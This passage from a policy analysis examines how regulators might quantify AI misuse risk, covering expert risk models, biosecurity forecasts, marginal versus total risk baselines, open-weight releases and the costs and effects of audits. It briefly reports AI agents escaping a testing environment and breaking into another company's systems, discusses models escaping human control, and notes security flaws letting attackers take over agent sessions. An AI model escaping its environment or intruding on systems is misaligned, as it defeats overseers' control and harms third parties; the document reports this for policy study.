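More benchmark results of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which people attempt a realistic task with and without AI. Their own sample was very small, with only seven experts answering every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

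Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built full risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 experts, nine of whom took part and worked on only one of the models. That model covered attacks on small and medium-sized companies using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for it, with reasons and a range for each. The process takes weeks or months.

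For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, where they could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total loss was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a more capable AI model a lower score than a weaker one, even though the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could.

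The AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. It also fell because the estimates without AI included a small chance of very large losses, which raises the average, while the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left out such losses. The average could therefore fall even if AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the results support that advice. They published the numbers so that other experts could say exactly which ones they dispute.

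### Forecasting an epidemic

There is much less historical evidence about biological attacks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The institute asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities or governments and companies took certain precautions.

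| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Given this result, the experts' answers, read literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. But an expert who learned that AI had passed the test years early might reasonably decide that passing it was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

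GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches figures of a similar size with a simple risk model that combines case studies, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and the estimate of harm depends as much on that average as on the probability.

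A laboratory trial later tested one of the assumptions behind such estimates. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and the others could also use language models from the summer of 2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with forecasts that 77 people made beforehand.

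| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages mean that about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could be as high as about 13%, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. But the 27% that the median forecaster expected is very unlikely, at least for beginners using those models. After experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, forecasters overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A regulator who inferred the risk from test scores alone could therefore have overestimated it.

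Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together. Conformity may explain part of this convergence, because the participants had also seen one another's answers.

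The forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the beginners with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. A regulator could collect such answers before a trial, so that everyone knew how much a given result should change the estimate.

Opinions differ even more about harms that have never happened. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning roughly human extinction or something comparably permanent. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimate. Language models' answers to the same question were closer together, with the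 middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Checking these estimates against outcomes would mean waiting for the disasters they are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes, or comparing several risk models built in different ways. Two models might give different estimates of the total loss but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That would be enough to decide which safeguard to adopt first, but not whether a system meets a numerical limit.

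### Evidence a regulator could compel

Developers, attackers and victims hold much of the information these estimates lack. Regulators can't make attackers report failed attacks, but the law could require companies to provide three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it helps estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The success rate at each step | Test conditions differ from real attacks |
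| Incident reports | The number of attacks and the damage | Reports often omit the role of AI |
| Usage data | The number of actors and attempts | Developers can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers |

Companies publish some evaluation results, but they can choose which ones, and differences in method make the results hard to compare. The workshop participants wanted standard reporting formats and tests designed for particular risk scenarios. A regulator could require both. It could also ask for the results of unsuccessful tests and for details of how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, since a low score may only mean that they gave up early.

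Incident reports are more useful if they include failed attacks. A hundred known successes could come from 200 attempts, a success rate of 50%, or from 10,000, a rate of 1%. Attackers seldom publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues add that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI contributed to an attack, even when other sources confirm it. California's rule that developers must report critical safety incidents helps a little, but the companies that suffer a cyberattack are often not AI developers. A reporting duty that also covered victims would provide more of the missing data, especially if they had to report whether AI was involved.

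Usage data would show how many people try to misuse a model and how often the safeguards stop them. Murray and colleagues' paper on risk modelling describes a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real cases involving AI and cyberattacks, so the researchers could choose scenarios that resembled what attackers were doing. A regulator could ask developers for regular counts of blocked requests, banned accounts, confirmed attacks and total users. It would not need to read ordinary customers' conversations. Some of the details could help attackers, so the regulator might see the full data while the public saw a summary.

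Some of this evidence will become harder to collect. Every estimate of what AI adds to an attack needs a comparison figure for attacks made without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become difficult to identify as people build AI into their ordinary tools. Analysts may then have to recruit volunteers and run trials like Active Site's to find out what people can do without AI.

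## Limits on total risk and limits on added risk

A law could limit the total risk of some harm, such as cyberattacks on large companies, or only the part that an AI system adds to it. Added risk, which the literature usually calls marginal risk, is the difference between two estimates:

added risk = risk with the AI system − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the situation that analysts compare the system with. In the invented example of criminals attacking large companies, the expected loss was $1.8 billion a year with the model and $1 billion without it, so the model added $0.8 billion. The same subtraction works for probabilities. The chance of losing at least $2 billion in a year rose from about 14% to 49%, so the model added 35 percentage points.

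Koessler and colleagues advise stating added risk as an amount, not as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They think limits on added risk usually suit harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not harms that AI would create, such as a model escaping human control. Murray and colleagues likewise note that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. If the risk without AI is zero, the added risk equals the total risk.

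### The choice of baseline

Suppose the criminals in the example could already use other AI models before the new one came out. The baseline figures in the second and third rows are invented too.

| Baseline | Expected yearly loss in the baseline | Loss the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The company's previous model is available | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
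| Rivals' current models are available | $1.7 billion | $0.1 billion |

The new model and the damage are the same in every row, but the added loss varies by a factor of eight. A law that limited added risk without specifying a baseline would let each developer choose the one that gives the smallest added loss.

Murray and colleagues use a world without language models as the baseline for their risk models. Studies of how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks typically compare it with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anthropic fixes the baseline at a past date in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which compares its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

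The same threshold also uses human experts as a baseline. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. For AI that takes over an existing job, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the system with the process it replaces, since often nobody knows the correct answers well enough to score either one separately.

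Developers often compare a new model with earlier ones in testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests that use models developers have already evaluated as the baseline. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for example, developers may infer that it poses less biological risk.

Rivals' models are the most disputed baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). Amazon looked for material help beyond "existing tools", which might include other companies' models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic allowed themselves to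 relax some safeguards if a comparable model had weaker ones.

Meta's version was the most permissive. A model met Meta's "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would meet the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other one.

### When the two limits disagree

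The example model passes or fails depending on which quantity the law limits and where it sets the level.

| Limit on the expected yearly loss | The example model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total of $2 billion | $1.8 billion | Pass |
| Added $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | Fail |
| Total of $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | Fail |
| Added $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Pass |

A total limit can also hold a developer responsible for other people's conduct. If criminals without AI already caused $2.1 billion of damage a year, a regulator enforcing a total limit of $2 billion would have to refuse even a model that helped defenders and cut the damage to $2.05 billion.

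The best argument for limiting added risk is that it is the part of the risk that a decision about the model can change. If the regulator refuses the example model, criminals still cause $1 billion of damage a year. The refusal prevents the additional $0.8 billion, so that is the amount to weigh against the model's benefits.

However, the only baseline this argument supports is the world as it would be if the developer withheld the model. If rivals' models are already available, that world includes them, and withholding the new model prevents only $0.1 billion. Anyone who defends limits on added risk this way has to accept a baseline that changes whenever a rival releases a model.

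Williams and colleagues also argue that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. This is true when testers can run the same task with and without AI, but it is less clear when analysts have to estimate the risk in both cases. In the example, uncertainty about the success rate produced a threefold range for the total loss and a tenfold range for the added loss. Both ranges are $2.34 billion wide, but the added loss is smaller, so the same error is larger relative to it.

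### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach, has a section on added risk. A clause quoted by Williams and colleagues lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

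Confirming all this would be difficult because companies struggle to measure their own models' abilities, and rivals may keep their safeguards secret. Even with perfect information, matching a rival leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. A criminal may use the best-known model, in which case its safeguards matter even if a lesser-known model has none.

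A rival's bad behaviour is an even weaker excuse for adding accident risk. If one model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, releasing a second that does the same exposes more patients. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to using added risk at all. It imagines a poorly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Even if nine other laboratories were just as bad, this one would add 0.9 percentage points, so a correct calculation of added risk would still show that it was unacceptable. The objection is much stronger when the individual risks are large. A commenter on the post supposes that three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance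 of a disaster is then 99.2%, compared with 96% without the third developer. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 points and could meet a 5-point limit on added risk despite being 80% likely to cause a disaster.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

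The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had a similar exception. GovAI points out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. The current policy requires Anthropic to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that it adds little risk, it must also publish how it compares with competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These disclosures are useful because a company that is allowed to proceed when its added risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small, as GovAI notes of the old exception.

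### How small increases add up

Suppose a law lets each new model raise the expected loss by up to 20% over the level before its release. Starting from $1 billion, five releases that each use the full allowance have this effect:

| Release | Expected yearly loss | Increase over the last release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.20 billion | 20% | 20% |
| Second | $1.44 billion | 20% | 44% |
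| Third | $1.73 billion | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth | $2.07 billion | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | $2.49 billion | 20% | 149% |

Every release passes, but after five releases the loss is about 2.5 times what it was (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). A total limit of $2 billion would have stopped the fourth release. After ten releases the loss would be $6.2 billion. Limiting the increase per release to an amount instead of a percentage, as Koessler and colleagues advise, would slow this growth but not stop it. With an allowance of $0.2 billion per release, the loss would reach $2 billion after five releases and $3 billion after ten.

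This is the worst case under the rule. Some releases would use less than the full allowance, and better defences could reduce the loss between releases. But the rule itself does not stop the growth, and a regulator examining one release at a time might not notice it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges this problem in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), where it calls it "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody.

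One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. If it were fixed at $1 billion with an allowance of 20%, the second release in the table would fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, recommends that developers at least state whether their baseline includes modern AI, and that they prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

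But a fixed baseline loses the main advantage of limiting added risk. Once rivals' models give criminals the same help, a regulator could refuse a new model for adding $0.8 billion to the 2023 level, even though refusing it would prevent almost no harm. The Frontier Model Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company would fall behind less careful ones if it were the only one keeping to an old standard. The second objection is much weaker against a law that binds every company.

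If the regulator counts the damage from all models together, a limit on added risk above a fixed baseline is equivalent to a limit on total risk. For example, allowing $0.5 billion in damage above a fixed baseline of $1 billion caps the total at $1.5 billion. If the regulator tests each model separately against the fixed baseline, the combined risk can still grow with the number of models.

### Sharing out a total limit

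A regulator could instead set a total limit and give each developer a share. If the limit were $2 billion and crime without AI cost $1 billion, developers would have $1 billion to divide. Five developers with equal shares would get $200 million each, but a sixth would get nothing unless the others gave up part of theirs. Shares based on the number of users would favour the largest companies. Models from countries outside the regulator's reach would use up part of the $1 billion without having been given a share.

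It is also unclear how to divide the added risk among companies. Suppose that in the example one company's model caused the extra attacks and another's caused the higher success rate. The first alone would add $0.2 billion and the second alone $0.5 billion, but together they add $0.8 billion. The remaining $0.1 billion exists only because criminals can use both. If the regulator assigns it to whichever company releases second, each company has a reason to release first. Averaging over the two possible release orders gives $0.25 billion and $0.55 billion, which add up to the total, but with ten models there are more than 3.6 million orders to average over.

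*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to the system's risk. British aviation officials similarly divided a risk allowance among an aircraft's possible failures. In both cases the parts belong to one product, so its maker can reduce one risk to make room for another. Competing developers have no common owner who could make such trade-offs between them. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an open problem, partly for standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations to solve.

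### The European rail rule

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams et al. and Ziosi et al. both cite it as a precedent for limiting added risk.

The baseline in this rule moves, but the permitted increase is zero, so risk cannot build up from one system to the next. If each of five new systems carries 10% less risk than the one before, the fifth has 59% of the original risk, and the sixth may not exceed that level. The AI policies that use rivals' models as a baseline do not prevent risk from building up in this way, because a rival with weaker safeguards can lower the standard.

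The rule suits systems that replace existing ones. A new signalling system does the same job as the old one, so engineers can compare the two. Similarly, if a program replaced human staff in checking loan applications, a regulator could require it to make no more harmful errors than they did. But a frontier model mostly adds new abilities to the world without removing old ones. Under a strict version of the rail rule, the example model would have to stay off the market until its safeguards, or its help to defenders, offset the whole $0.8 billion.

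### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a limit on added risk because their release changes the baseline permanently. Suppose a company keeps its model on its own servers, with filters that hold the added loss to $0.1 billion, and a rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Criminals remove the filters from their copies, and the loss rises to $1.8 billion. No regulator can recall those copies, so from then on another model with the same abilities would add little to the loss, whether or not it had filters.

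*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, and considers the model's added risk minimal if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a closed model may have the same abilities but refuse to use them for an attacker. Equal test scores therefore don't show that the open release adds no risk. The right baseline is the help that attackers can get from the closed model with its filters on.

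*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects comparing each open-weight release with the last one as a "slippery slope". The EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies use open models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do the same for other safeguards.

A developer might also argue that someone else will soon publish a similar model. If a rival will do so in six months, waiting prevents only half a year of added loss, or $0.4 billion in the example. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates include rivals' expected models, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

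The added risk can also grow after release, as people retrain the model or connect it to better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore holds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow. It calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed ones. Monitoring can show that the estimate was too low, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. Before approving a release, the regulator would need tests of versions with the safeguards removed and the dangerous skills deliberately strengthened, plus a margin for improvements nobody has thought of yet.

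## What accountability measures cost and what they achieve

A regulator who limits risk also decides how much companies must spend to stay within the limit. To set the limit well, the regulator needs to know which levels of risk companies can reach, what each level costs, and where further reduction stops being worth the money.

In the invented example of criminals attacking large companies, they make 120 attacks a year when the AI model is available. Of these, 3% succeed, and each success costs $500 million. The developer could add three accountability measures, one on top of another, and fix the faults they reveal.

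| Measure added | Its yearly cost | Success rate afterwards | Expected loss afterwards | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | $1.8 billion | – |
| Yearly outside audit | $40 million | 2.5% | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
| Continuous outside testing | $100 million | 2.2% | $1.32 billion | $180 million |
| Repeat testing by another team | $150 million | 2.1% | $1.26 billion | $60 million |

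The audit and the continuous testing save more than they cost, but the repeat testing costs $150 million and prevents only $60 million of damage. A regulator who wanted to require only the first two measures would set the limit at about $1.32 billion. One who applied ALARP with a factor of 10 would also require the repeat testing, since it costs only 2.5 times what it saves. A limit of $1 billion would amount to a ban, because these measures cannot meet it.

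Governments and researchers have estimated some of the costs of accountability measures for real AI systems, but they know very little about how much harm each measure prevents.

### The EU's 17%

The best-known cost figure is that the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. It comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2022), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the European Commission ordered and first released in 2021. They estimated that the Act's requirements on data, records, user information, human oversight and accuracy would cost about €29,000 a year for one high-risk system, or 17% of a typical development cost of €170,000.

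Many people have applied this figure too widely. CEPS (2021), the think tank that led the study, pointed out that the figure covers only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and only companies that would otherwise meet none of the requirements. If high-risk systems cost about as much as others, the average across all AI systems is at most 1.7%.

The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, estimated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. Part of the dispute was over whether to count quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own work. The centre's analyst, Ben Mueller, included them at hundreds of thousands of euros each. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had them, so counting them would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When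 AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The baseline problem therefore applies to costs too, because a rule's cost includes only what companies would not have spent without it.

The centre also said that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false and that the centre had confused the impact assessment with a supporting study. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats both the €400,000 and the 17% figures. All these estimates date from before any company had to comply, so none reflects actual spending.

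### California's estimate

California has published more detailed figures. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted rules that require many businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the risks of using personal data. Businesses must also tell people when software makes significant decisions about them, such as whether to hire them.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that an earlier draft would cost the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years.

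| Part of the draft rules | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Duties on automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

The economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They based the hours on conversations with industry and counted only work that earlier law did not require. For the duties on automated decisions, they used their own judgement and assumed four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, or $21,874 to $32,810. They didn't know how many businesses these two sets of duties would affect, so they averaged the results for 25%, 50% and 100% of businesses.

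Critics thought these figures were too low. CMC (2024), in comments published by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that they cover wages and contractors but not how consumers and businesses would react to the rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, noted that a business hiring consultants at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for a risk assessment. He also used three language models to estimate the hours; the estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580, and those from ChatGPT ranged from 90 to 250. These are also guesses, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

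Rinehart's ten-year totals look wrong. He uses the official numbers to put the cost of risk assessments at $4–7 billion, but $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year add up to $0.5–0.8 billion.

The agency later narrowed the rules, and its estimate of their ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). It dropped, among other duties, the duty to check that software that identifies or profiles people by their physical features works properly and does not discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this change simplifies matters for businesses, but the agency did not quantify the protection that people lost.

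The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* forecasts $282 billion in benefits over ten years, almost 60 times the cost. All of it comes from reduced cybercrime, including $111 billion in 2037 alone. Yet Californians reported losing nearly $2.2 billion to internet crime in 2023, according to FBI figures cited by Behnke and colleagues. Many victims don't report their losses, and cybercrime is growing, but it's hard to believe that the rules could prevent 50 times that amount in a single year. The $282 billion includes nothing for the duties on automated decisions, the part of the rules most relevant to AI, because the economists could not put a value on their benefits.

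The statement also can't show whether stricter rules would be worth their cost. It lists one alternative meant to be less strict than the final rules, with costs of $7.8 billion and benefits of $60.1 billion, and one meant to be stricter, with costs of $19.6 billion and benefits of $186 billion. Both have higher costs and smaller benefits than the final rules, probably because the agency recalculated the figures for its own rules after narrowing them, but not those for the alternatives.

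### What Washington learned about the cost of audits

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on information policy, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*. The agency asked the public what AI audits cost, who should pay, and how to weigh the costs against the benefits. It also asked whether accountability practices can have much effect "in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds".

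*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) summarises comments to NTIA from more than 1,400 people and organisations, but the comments contained little hard data on cost. The US Chamber of Commerce said an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group responded that this is modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Protofect said that costs vary widely with the size of the company and the complexity of its data. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, attributed the cost to technical, legal and social expertise, the creation of test data, and computation.

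Commenters also suggested ways to cut costs. A shared standards board could set criteria so that each auditor doesn't have to invent its own. Auditors could submit specific questions instead of receiving all of a company's data, and they could build on checks the company already makes. Industry associations or the government could help companies comply.

Qualified auditors are scarce, which also raises the price of audits. Goodman notes that strict independence rules could shrink the supply further and raise costs, at least for a while, but looser rules could make audits less effective. A regulator who suddenly required audits of every frontier model might therefore get worse audits at a higher price than one who gave auditors time to train.

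NTIA's eight recommendations included that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, and that the government improve its capacity to deal with AI across industries, for example by keeping registers of AI incidents and audits. NTIA concluded that information and evaluations create accountability only if they lead to consequences, such as legal liability or regulation. It wanted auditors to check whether a system's risk was acceptable, but left the threshold for acceptable risk to evaluators and benchmarks.

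Few of these recommendations became binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the federal work, and the Senate talks on AI safety stalled in 2026. The White House accord includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary. California's legislators also dropped an audit requirement. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed required a yearly audit by an independent third party, but SB 53 does not.

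### Paying for audits with access

Companies worry about audit fees and about revealing trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier audit as one based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which companies are reluctant to give.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors could make do with less access if they had more of other resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each one could see into a model, how many questions it could ask, and how large it was. The networks had three tasks:

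- **Unfairness.** They estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More questions and larger auditors helped more than deeper access.
- **Tampering.** They had to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Here access to the inner workings was decisive.
- **Lies.** They judged whether a language model was lying. Seeing one internal layer helped a lot, but seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

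A regulator could therefore accept less access for a fairness audit in return for more data, but would have to require access if it suspected tampering. The experiments used small models for the first two tasks and four language models for the third, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models.

### What tests and reports cost

Automated tests of AI models can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which would cost roughly $5,500 at that price. The cost rises to $5.5 million for a limit of 1 in a million, and to $5.5 billion for aviation's limit of 1 in a billion. A stricter limit is therefore more expensive to check, even if the system already meets it.

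Tests with human participants cost much more. In the laboratory trial described earlier, 153 beginners had eight weeks to work on tasks involved in making a virus. If we assume that each spent 20 hours a week and earned $25 an hour, their time alone would have cost about $600,000.

The best official estimate of what disclosure would cost frontier developers comes from a proposed Biden administration rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart reports that the department expected at most 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Industry groups said this estimate was far too low. One executive, who ran a payments business rather than an AI developer, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

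Even $815,500 would be a small expense for the companies concerned. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California and New York apply most of their frontier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the reports would cost 0.16% of revenue. This figure is only a rough guide because the state laws and the federal rule have different requirements. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own spending and lists several costs as unknown, including the cost of enforcing whistleblower protections.

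Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes are often poor, and a regulator should expect errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress. The review found one estimate that was too low by up to $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The closest comparison for AI incident reporting is the US scheme for reporting cyberattacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the cost of running that scheme at billions of dollars over ten years. It predicts, without measuring them, that the benefits will be far greater because cyberattacks do so much damage. A scheme for a dozen or so AI developers would handle far fewer reports, so it should cost much less.

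How much incident reporting achieves depends largely on which incidents companies have to report. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law did not require a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation surely cost little, but one with such limits can easily miss the cause of the problem.

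### What the measures have achieved

New York City has the best-studied audit law for AI. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to select candidates must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.2 still complies if it publishes the result.

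In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, since employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that enforcement was weak too. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

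Both studies measured whether employers and officials did what the law requires, but not whether the law reduced discrimination. It might have reduced discrimination if employers abandoned bad tools to avoid publishing their results, or it might have had no effect.

An audit of face-analysis software offers better evidence of improvement. In 2018 researchers published error rates for products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

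The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes it more likely that the audit caused the improvement, although five companies are a small sample. Both tests also used the same photographs, so the companies could have tuned their software to them. A fall in test errors is better evidence of reduced harm than a count of published reports, but it doesn't show that harm fell.

Outside testers have also found serious faults in frontier AI products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them with another technique to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These cases show that outside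 testing can lead to quick fixes, but nobody knows how many attackers would have found the same flaws.

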